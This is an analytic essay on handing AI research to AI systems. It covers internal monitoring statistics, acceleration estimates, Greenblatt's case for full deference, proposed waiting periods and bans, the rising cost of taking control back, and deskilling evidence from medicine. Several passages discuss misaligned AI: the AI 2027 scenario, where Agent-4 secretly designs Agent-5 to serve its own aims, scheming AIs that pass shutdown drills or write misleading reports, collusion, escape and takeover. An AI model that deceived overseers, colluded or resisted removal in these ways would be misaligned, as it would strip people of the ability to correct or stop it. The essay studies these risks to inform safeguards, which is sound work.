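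About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a human. Staff also see what their own agents produce, so those cases aren't the only human oversight, but most of the monitoring and most of the work are now automated.

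Humans have kept more control over the direction of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the remaining human advantage as research taste, the ability to see which problems matter and which approaches are dead ends. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers it "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods could give AI that ability. But the advantage seems to be shrinking. When Anthropic compared choices of the next step in research sessions, its best model beat the human choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to a summary by gentic.news. Choosing the next step is a much smaller decision than choosing what to study for the next two years.

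METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining how much the use of AI has sped Anthropic up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes its main finding that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

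Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that publishing it would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. The index may also exaggerate how much the models have improved, because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

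In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight, but it is compatible with a much smaller gain for the company. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the whole project goes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. Speeding up 55 percent of the work twelvefold only doubles the overall pace, because everyone still has to wait for the other 45 percent. Anthropic has already met this limit, with human review of code now the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

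Amdahl's law also explains why there will be pressure to cut the remaining human work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 10 days of human review. Dropping the review would save 10 percent of the time. If AI cuts the other 90 days of work to 9, the project takes 19 days, and dropping the review would save more than half the time. The manager now has a much stronger reason to drop the review, even though it may catch as many mistakes as before.

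Other leading companies have published less. OpenAI has reported "strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. Recursive self-improvement means that AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. These remarks suggest Anthropic isn't unusual, but they include no measurements.

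### From single tasks to full deference

Ryan Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research describes full deference, which this could lead to. AIs would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers such as a rival's badly made AI, and choose the strategy. People would use and trust them for everything, and would be in serious trouble if the AIs turned out to be seeking power. In Kokotajlo's terms, full deference combines trust-handoff with a nearly complete decision-handoff, at least over safety at an AI company.

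Greenblatt would still leave some matters to humans, such as how people should govern the Earth in the long run. The AIs would remain corrigible to some group of people or to an institution that people run. So full deference, if it works, is closer to hiring a surgeon than to giving up control permanently. The patient doesn't direct the operation but expects to make her own decisions afterwards. Unlike the patient, though, the company would have no outside body to complain to.

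Well before it hands all AI research to AI, a company can defer to AI on individual tasks. It might let AI design all the safety tests for a new model, without checking the designs, but have people decide whether to train the model. It can also hand over some whole domains and keep others. If its AIs were reliable at everything except strategy, people could handle strategy until later AIs were ready for it. The company's remaining safeguards might catch only some kinds of misaligned AI.

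All of this can happen gradually, but Greenblatt doesn't think a company could stay partway through the handoff for long. Once AIs are good enough at improving their successors, he thinks people should move to full deference, because human work could quickly become too slow to compete. A company that wanted to know when it was making that move would have to reserve certain tasks for people in advance, such as approving the next model's goals, and treat giving them up as a formal decision.

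Greenblatt would defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy. Weaker AIs are less likely to scheme, less able to take over if they do, and easier to oversee on any given task. AIs no smarter than top human experts might still work more than 30 times as fast, so a company would gain little by waiting for smarter ones. If smarter AIs turned out to be much better at hard work that can't be checked, the company would have to weigh that benefit against the greater danger of scheming. He expects this tradeoff to be difficult to estimate, even at the time.

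Greenblatt's advice amounts to deferring to AI once it can run safety research but before it becomes too hard to oversee, and that window might be short. Suppose that an AI can run safety research when it scores 100 on some scale and becomes too hard to oversee at 120. If scores rise by 5 points a month, a company has four months in which to defer. If research doubles in speed, it has two, and if the next model jumps from 95 to 125, it has none. Nobody has such a scale, and Greenblatt isn't sure which abilities an AI needs to reach the minimum. For example, he tentatively thinks that AIs could manage without learning as efficiently as the best human experts, since they can use more data. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, which suggests that companies may reach the window sooner than even close observers expected.

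### Could AI correct its own successors?

Greenblatt doesn't require the first AIs to be perfectly aligned or wise. He hopes that they will make the next generation somewhat more aligned, wise and competent than themselves, and that each generation will do the same. He calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference". The image is of a ball that rolls towards the bottom from anywhere inside a basin but rolls away if placed just outside the rim.

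A toy calculation shows how much could depend on the starting point. Let f be the amount of misalignment in one generation, on an arbitrary scale, and suppose that the next generation has

f²/10.

The rim of the basin is at 10. An AI that starts at 8 produces successors at 6.4, then 4.1, then 1.7, so the flaws almost disappear. An AI that starts at 12 produces successors at 14.4, then 20.7, then 43. A tester with imprecise instruments might not be able to tell the two cases apart in the first few months. The formula is invented, and nobody has measured anything like it in real AIs. But if the basin exists, what matters about the first generation is which side of the rim it is on, and testers can't determine that from a reassuring average score.

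To be inside the basin, an AI has to want to help, and also has to anticipate safety problems, judge confusing research that nobody can check, decide when to pause capabilities work, and keep up with rivals. Greenblatt calls the extra effort a tax, meaning the work needed to stay in the basin relative to the work needed to make AI more capable. He thinks the tax could be negligible, or that staying in the basin could take ten times as much work as improving capabilities.

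In one week in July, Anthropic gave safety work about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the part that AI drove, according to Mint. A tenfold tax would require giving safety more than 90 percent. This comparison is loose because some safety work needs little computing power, and not all safety work would help AIs improve their successors. Greenblatt also expects the tax to fall as AI labour becomes abundant. Even so, a company with present-day priorities could meet only a very low tax.

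If there is no basin, people could still defer to AIs on many tasks, but not on making further deference safe. They would need some other long-term plan. Greenblatt mentions computer emulations of human minds and a pause of several decades while humans do the alignment research, and he thinks both would be harder to achieve. He is fairly confident that something like the basin is real. He finds it more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to reach than that it doesn't exist.

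Given a good start and only a small or moderate lead over other dangers, such as one month, he puts the chance that the AIs would successfully manage the risks at over 90 percent. This figure is his judgment, and he marks it with a question mark. His post also mostly assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming, and that the AIs don't behave differently because they know they are being tested. If the chance of a good start were 50 percent, his figure would imply only about a 45 percent chance of succeeding by that route. He says that deferring in a rush would carry huge risks and that buying more time would be much better, but he also thinks people may have to trust the AIs despite serious doubt.

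A month's lead may be enough because the AIs could use it to gain more time, for example by negotiating with foreign rivals or sharing alignment methods with them. The estimate therefore depends on diplomacy as well as alignment. Christiano was less hopeful about leads. In the 2018 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he expected the first developers of powerful AI to have little time to spare, because many other AIs would already be almost as good.

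### Trusting an AI next year

In the replies to *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Greenblatt wrote that a full decision-handoff is likely to go well only if the AIs meet three requirements. They have to be wise and competent even at open-ended tasks that are extremely hard to check, such as deciding an AI company's safety strategy. They have to be really trying to do what people want on those tasks. And they have to seek little or no power for their own ends.

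Greenblatt thought that a lack of wisdom or of effort on uncheckable tasks might be a larger obstacle in practice than power-seeking. For example, trainers may have rewarded an AI for strategic advice that only sounded good. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace doesn't help much here, because it concerns tasks that are easy to check. A company could therefore have excellent evidence that AI speeds up its research but almost no evidence that AI can judge what the research should be for.

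Christiano raised a further difficulty in 2018: an AI that people come to trust in 2042 has not been trained on the conditions of 2043. Its record of good behaviour covers only the situations it has met so far, and 2043 may bring new technologies, new rivals and arguments that no human or AI has yet considered. The problem is worse for an AI that does research than for one that collects taxes, where most of next year's returns will probably look like this year's, because a research AI's own discoveries help create unfamiliar conditions.

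Greenblatt's basin is a partial answer to this. The AI of 2042 only has to produce and check a good AI for 2043, which then does the same for 2044, so it doesn't have to handle every future situation. But checking the successor is already a 2043 task, because the successor may be cleverer than any AI the older one has examined. One good inspection at the start is therefore not enough. People would have to decide again with each generation whether to trust the new AI, or trust the AIs to decide that for them.

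AI research has an unusual set of possible decision points because companies train new models in separate runs, and somebody has to decide whether to let each model work on its successor. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic recently postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. AI's share of the research may grow gradually, but these decisions are discrete, and rules could require people to take them seriously.

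### Rules that would force a decision

Companies, their employees and politicians have proposed several such rules. They differ a great deal in what happens if nobody acts.

| Rule | What triggers it | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in company safety frameworks | The company finds that AI has automated or greatly accelerated its research | Research continues |
| International tools for pacing AI | Governments agree to build and use them | Research continues |
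| Waiting period | A company finishes training a much stronger model | The model joins the research when the wait ends |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | A company lets AI build its successor | The practice stays illegal |

**Company thresholds.** OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets its "high" threshold at a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its "critical" threshold is fully automated AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI committed to halting development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has separate thresholds for AI that has substantially accelerated progress and AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. The 2025 version of Anthropic's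 Responsible Scaling Policy had one threshold for automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher and another for "dramatic acceleration", defined as two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year.

These thresholds measure different things. A company might double its pace with human researchers in charge, as METR thinks Anthropic has done, and still be far from full automation. A threshold based on acceleration would detect this, but only after the acceleration had begun. OpenAI's threshold requires several months at five times the old speed, so a company would make more than a year of progress, at the 2024 rate, before meeting it.

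Even a numerical threshold can be disputed. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading its report that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Whether it has may depend on the baseline. METR compared the present pace with March 2024 to October 2025, and Infobae notes METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Measured against a faster period, the same progress would be less than a doubling. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would report in the coming weeks on where it stood against its policy.

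A more basic objection is that companies judge themselves. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because its models had become too capable for most of the autonomy tests. A small survey is poor evidence for a decision this important, especially when the respondents work for the company that would have to slow down.

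**International pacing.** In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools would make it possible to slow down, but the letter sets no date or level of capability at which anyone would have to use them. Anthropic had made a similar argument in June. It said that if one laboratory paused alone, this would change only who was leading, and it wanted a system that would let laboratories in several countries slow down together and verify that the others had done so.

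The obvious weakness is that governments may never build the tools, or may build them and not use them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. But some of the coordination this would need is legally difficult without government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. So the letter's request seems sensible even for people who want companies to take the lead, because a company can't rely on a rival's promise it can't check.

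The most specific rule proposed so far is a waiting period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for American legislation to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, though he rejects a general pause. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own.

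The wait would not stop research, because staff could continue with the old model. If research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of w days delays the company by

w·(1 − 1/k)

days. When k is 1.25, a 90-day wait costs 18 days. When k is 10, it costs 81. The rule therefore slows a company most when the new model would have accelerated it most, which fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

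Many critics think the delay is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a level at which Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining a year would take about four generations with 90-day waits and 26 with 14-day waits. Both counts assume that all capability research stops during the waits, so the real numbers would be higher.

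The longer wait could still be a serious constraint at the current pace. The Indian Express reported that METR learned Anthropic had finished training three internal models between July and October. A 90-day wait would have kept the July model out of capability research until October, when its successors were already arriving. Such delays would give companies a reason to describe each model as only slightly better than the last. Legislators could prevent this by requiring that every new model be compared with the last one that completed a wait, as the Pentagon's directive compares a modified weapon with the approved version.

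Anthropic has not adopted the 60-to-90-day wait alone, and Häggström considers this indefensible for a company that may be on course to destroy the world. The best argument for waiting together is that waiting uses up the lead that Greenblatt wants to reserve for alignment. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead could therefore lose most of it in one 90-day wait. A law would make its American rivals wait too, but not Chinese companies, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months behind. Several long waits could use up that lead as well.

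Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could stop it. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut others out. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which protects smaller ones until they grow enough to compete at the frontier. An agency that could extend one company's wait and not another's would still be very powerful, so the law would need to specify the grounds for an extension and allow an appeal. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz has the opposite worry, that companies might comply on paper with Amodei's related proposals for risk reports and testing while no one has the power to refuse permission.

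Because safety work is exempt from the wait, the new model could from its first day help design the methods that align its successor. Greenblatt hopes AIs will do this work, and it is useful if the model is trustworthy. But a scheming model would have the most to gain from influencing alignment research, and a longer wait would not solve this problem. The wait would slow the growth of capability but still let the model influence how its successor is aligned, so it would help most if people used the time to find out whether the model can be trusted with alignment research.

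**Bans.** The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna called in September for a ban on self-improving AI, along with liability and criminal penalties. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Under a ban, anyone who wanted to hand AI research to AI would first have to persuade a legislature to change the law. A ban also doesn't depend on a company measuring its own progress or on officials acting within 90 days.

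Amodei objects that stopping development would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would sacrifice great benefits. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that the argument about authoritarian states doesn't apply to a pause that includes China, and that Amodei should say whether he would support one. Amodei's remaining reasons depend heavily on his confidence that AI can be built safely, which he asserts in the essay more than he defends.

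A ban also has to define what it forbids. AI companies have used AI for years to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters training data. A ban on all AI that helps improve AI would prohibit such routine work, which few people fear. A ban that covered only AI that builds its successor with no human involvement could be supported by almost everyone, including Amodei, who calls that practice dangerous for any company. But a company could comply with this narrower ban by employing someone to click "approve", as it could under Europe's rule on automated decisions. A better law would name the decisions that people must make themselves, such as which goals to train into the next model, and require evidence that they had enough time and understanding to refuse.

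## When does control become hard to take back?

The right to refuse each new step doesn't let people undo the steps they have already approved. A company that declines to train another model may still depend on its current AI to write its code, secure its network and advise its board. People could lose the ability to take this work back long before anything looked wrong.

### The point of no return

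In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that people planning careers in AI safety should ask when the point of no return will come, after which the people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. Career planners often ask instead when AIs will take political control of the world. The point of no return might come years before AI transforms the economy. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who reasons similarly about climate change, whose effects arrive long after it is too late to prevent them.

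Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a company has a superhuman AI that it hasn't released and doesn't know how to align. Its rivals will soon release their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to. The AIs might need years to conquer the world, but nobody can stop them any more. In the second, fairly weak AIs are making so much money throughout the economy that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

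In the second and third examples, humans could still switch off every AI if they agreed to. Kokotajlo counts these situations as past the point of no return because worried people can't bring about that agreement. On a stricter definition, the point comes only when humans in general couldn't take back control even if they wanted to. The difference matters because a political defeat is sometimes temporary. A bad accident might change voters' minds about AI in the economy, but their opinions would have little effect on AIs that already controlled the army.

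Kokotajlo grants that influence might disappear over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. One critic replied that he treats this as an afterthought, when gradual loss is the reality and any single date only approximates it. Suppose a determined attempt to take control back would have an 80 percent chance of succeeding today, and that the chance halves every year. Two people who accept this forecast can still disagree about the date. If one sets the point of no return at a 50 percent chance, it is less than a year away, but if the other sets it at 15 percent, it is more than two years away. A date is therefore useful only if it comes with the probability used to set it.

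### September or December 2027?

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others, describes such a loss of control month by month. By September 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity and is secretly misaligned. Safety researchers find circumstantial evidence of the misalignment and ask the company to stop using Agent-4. In October, with a Chinese rival only two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's.

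In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo equates the point of no return in this ending with trust-handoff and dates it to around September 2027. The AIs keep obeying human orders for months afterwards. The scenario itself gives a later date. Humans could still probably "pull the plug" in December, which the narrator calls probably the last month in which they had any plausible chance of controlling their future. In mid-2028 officials still have to approve the AI's most important decisions, and they almost always do. Humans don't realise they are obsolete until around 2029.

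September fits Kokotajlo's looser definition, and December fits the stricter one. But September seems slightly early even by the looser definition, because two committee members could have reversed the October vote by changing their minds. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) notes that in the scenario's other ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

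This scenario is a story, not evidence. Its writers chose the events, and they warn that their forecast is much less grounded after 2026. It shows that it is coherent for people to lose control two years before they notice, but not that this is likely. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. If that pace had held since April 2025 and continued, the events the scenario places in September 2027 would fall between about December 2027 and September 2028. This adjustment covers only the speed of the technology, not whether a real company's AI would be misaligned or how a real committee would vote.

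### Why un-delegating is expensive

In a 2021 interview, Filan asked Christiano why people would find it hard to "un-delegate" work from AI. Christiano answered that they might have no comparably good alternative. He added that they might also be unsure whether things were going badly, and by the time they were sure, the AIs might have seized the machinery people would have used to reassign the work.

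Suppose that an AI balances supply and demand on a national electricity grid, and that the grid's operator is considering a return to human control. Let C be the cost of returning, p the chance that the AI is misaligned, H the harm it would do if it were misaligned and stayed in place, and r the chance that an attempt to remove it would succeed. If a failed attempt costs the same as a successful one, the operator should try when

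p·r·H > C, or in other words p > C/(r·H).

Suppose that leaving the AI in control would cause harm H of £1 billion with probability p. In the first year, returning to human control costs £10 million (C) and has a 90 percent chance of success (r), so the operator should act once p passes about 1 percent. Ten years later, it costs £100 million and has a 20 percent chance of success, so p has to reach 50 percent. The operator now needs far stronger evidence to justify removing the AI, even though it is no safer than before. If C rises above r·H, taking back control is not worthwhile even if the harm is certain, though it may still be possible.

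How hard it is to take control back from AI depends first on how much worse humans would do the job. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosing written cases scored 74 percent without AI and 76 percent with access to GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. A hospital that had let the model diagnose such cases by itself would lose 18 percentage points by returning to unaided doctors. This is one trial on written cases, and GPT-4 is an old model, so the loss could be larger today. Going back would be harder still if the hospital's rivals kept their AI.

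People who benefit from the arrangement can also raise C. On the electricity grid, they would include customers with lower bills, the firm that supplies the AI and the minister who takes credit for it. In *AI 2027*, senior officials come to feel that losing Agent-5 would be like losing their laptop and their best friend at once. Such people don't have to be corrupt or deceived, because on an ordinary day they are right that the service would get worse without AI. That makes it hard to argue for removing the AI because of a danger that hasn't appeared.

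The operator's estimate of p may stay low because the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for the committee in *AI 2027*, or because the AI writes the reports. Christiano compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens, and can't discover what is going on or whom to hold responsible. He expected that people would mostly not push back very hard and the world would "gradually drift off the rails". If people did push back, he thought violent conflict might follow. So years of peaceful cooperation with AI wouldn't show that people could end it.

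Christiano also worried that people's standards might change. A society that has gone down a bad path tends to be content with the result, and there is nobody outside it to point out the mistake. If an AI kept electricity cheap by letting remote villages lose power more often, engineers who had never known another system might consider it a success.

The remaining quantity, r, depends on who controls the means of removing the AI. If the AI guards the network, issues the passwords and schedules the engineers, an order to disconnect it has to pass through the AI. The operator can keep r higher by maintaining separate manual controls, but these are useful only if somebody still knows how to run a grid.

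### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported on 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four centres in Poland performed without AI, some in the three months before their centres introduced it and some in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

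Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that every participant had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. But the study was observational. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, although we would expect them to if the doctors had lost skill.

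A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then had it taken away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations at the start and 27.2 percent at the end. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then to 36.3 percent without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

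The trial was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some loss. Still, Pedersen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference between the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other colonoscopies, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital that took work back from AI would be at greatest risk in the first weeks, and should plan for extra staff then.

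In both countries the doctors kept steering the camera and removing growths themselves. A full handoff would end that daily practice, so neither study shows how quickly doctors would lose a skill they had stopped using.

Experiments in other fields also find harm, but over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. People did better with AI, but after losing it they did worse and were more likely to give up than people who had never had it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles used AI more when asking cost them less, and those who asked performed worse after it was gone, though this may be because weaker solvers asked more often. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and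 Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI were worse at understanding and debugging code and did not work significantly faster.

These experiments mostly concern people who are still learning. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an ability, from "never-skilling", the failure to develop it. Over decades, never-skilling could matter more. If 10 percent of a hospital's doctors leave each year, and their replacements have never made a diagnosis without AI, then after seven years fewer than half of the hospital's doctors will ever have done so, even if no doctor forgets anything.

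Deskilling may be easier to deal with. *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that it is the most visible kind of skill loss, because people do worse on tests they used to pass, and that restoring the practice is in principle a simple remedy. The US Naval Academy did this in 2015, when it resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. It could still find people who knew the method because it had dropped the requirement less than two decades earlier, whereas after fifty years it might have had to rely on books.

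### Would AI give decisions back?

People might not have to take control back, because AIs might return it. Cleo Nardo's post on civilisational handoff gives several possible reasons. The AIs might conclude that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it or because the danger that prompted it was exaggerated. Or they might finish a limited job, such as defeating a rogue AI, and return control before the next phase.

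AIs might hand control back to humans if they found that they couldn't continue without becoming more capable or entering unfamiliar conditions, and couldn't guarantee their own good behaviour if they did. Even misaligned AIs might hand it back if they knew they were misaligned and were still honest about that one fact. AIs might also do so if they noticed bad values spreading among them and wanted to act before they were affected themselves.

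Nardo's advice to keep human institutions in the meantime is sound, since an AI can't return decisions to a parliament that no longer exists. But most of these reasons apply to AIs that already want what people want. Handing back control would be most valuable if the AIs were scheming, but it would then depend on the AIs still being honest about their own misalignment after training had failed in other ways.

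One reader replied to the post that keeping the institutions isn't enough, because they can remain intact on paper while losing the competence to govern. Nardo expects people to be busy after a handoff, advising AIs on subjects such as philosophy and telling them what humans value. The reader objected that commenting on someone else's solution doesn't exercise the ability to produce one, choose it under pressure and carry it out. People learn to judge difficult work by doing it, and the most expensive decisions, which taught them the most, are the first they hand over. Their comments may keep sounding competent for years. If the AIs perform well, nothing exposes the loss, and money spent keeping humans in practice looks wasted.

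The reader called this decline silent, while *AI as Teammate* calls deskilling highly visible. Both can be right, because the decline shows up only if somebody tests people without AI. Medicine can do this with exams and detection rates, but a comparable test for a finance ministry is much harder to define.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo's team published in July 2026, illustrates how hard it could become to take back control even under a cautious plan. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and try to keep the process reversible. Yet by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two governments might be able to stop AI development then, but they could hardly ask people to return to work most of them hadn't done for years.

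### What could people measure?

The simplest measurement is a drill. The grid operator could switch the AI off for a weekend and record how long people took to take back control, how many people it took, and how much worse the service became. Repeating the drill every year would show whether C was rising. The operator should announce the first drill in advance for safety, but later drills would be more informative if they were unannounced.

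British regulators require banks to decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate and to show that they can stay within that limit. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function. But a bank can satisfy such rules by switching to another company's AI, which protects it if one supplier fails but doesn't show whether its own staff could do the work.

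Airlines come closer to measuring what people can do unaided. Their pilots take regular tests in simulators, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have them fly by hand more often, after finding an increase in manual handling errors. Sánchez recommends that hospitals measure doctors' performance both with and without AI. An organisation could also count how many of its staff had done each essential task unaided in the past year. This count would be inexpensive and would detect never-skilling before the last experienced people retired.

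Measuring r is harder. Managers could list every system that an order to disconnect the AI would have to pass through and count how many the AI runs. They could also give a harmless order that went against the AI's advice and check through a separate channel whether it took effect. These tests would detect confusion and dependence, but a scheming AI would have a strong reason to comply with a drill. A successful drill therefore shows that people can still do the work, but it is much weaker evidence that the AI would let them take it back.

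In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra proposes a more dramatic milestone: self-sufficient AI, which controls enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to maintain and expand itself if every human died. Until then AIs need human labour, which gives people some leverage. The milestone is concrete, but people would probably lose control before AI reached it, since AIs could use persuasion, payment or threats to keep people working for them. In *AI 2027*, humans lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027, before the AIs have built their robot economy.

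AI companies publish a good deal about how much work AI does, but none seems to have published results from a drill in which staff work without it. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is the closest thing to a measurement of C. It implies that giving up AI would slow the company from about 1.9 to 1.2 times its old pace, a loss of more than a third. The loss could be larger, because the calculation assumes Anthropic's researchers can still work as they did in 2025.

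## When must safeguards be in place?

If taking back control gets harder every year, people need working safeguards before it becomes impractical. They might develop these by trial and error, repairing each failure before the next one. But if one of the failures is too big to repair, the safeguard against it has to work the first time. AI researchers have argued for years about whether to expect a failure that big.

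### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made the best-known argument that people get only one try at alignment. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs an AI intelligent enough to kill everybody if it is misaligned. Developers can learn from weaker systems before then, but nobody would survive to learn from a failure on that try. He thought ordinary science could solve alignment if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

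Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that even a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since a drinker who is poisoned can't learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by practising on easier tasks that are similar enough. So a critical try with AI is alarming only if failure is fairly likely and people can't learn enough about stronger AI by practising on weaker AI.

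For Carlsmith, the critical try comes when AI first has a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. This is trust-handoff on the largest scale, because people can no longer rely on AI being too weak to do so, and their safety depends on its motives. They won't necessarily know when this happens, and there may be no exact moment, since each new AI might have a better chance of overpowering humans than the last.

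When safeguards must be in place also depends on how many AIs a takeover would need. One AI might be able to take over alone, or a group might by coordinating. Many AIs might also each seize some power without a common plan, in the same week or over several years, until humans had none left. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever strong enough to take over alone. Preventing a group from being strong enough is harder, because the natural defence against a superhuman hacker is another superhuman AI, and relying more on AIs to restrain one another gives them more power as a group.

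Cutting off private channels between AIs might prevent coordination, but it wouldn't stop them from all exploiting the same opportunity, such as a war. Power grabs are easier to survive when they are slow and spread out over time. If one AI escapes in January and another in July, people have six months to deal with the first. Safeguards against a lone AI have to work before any AI is strong enough to seize power by itself, while safeguards against collusion have to work before people start using AIs to guard one another.

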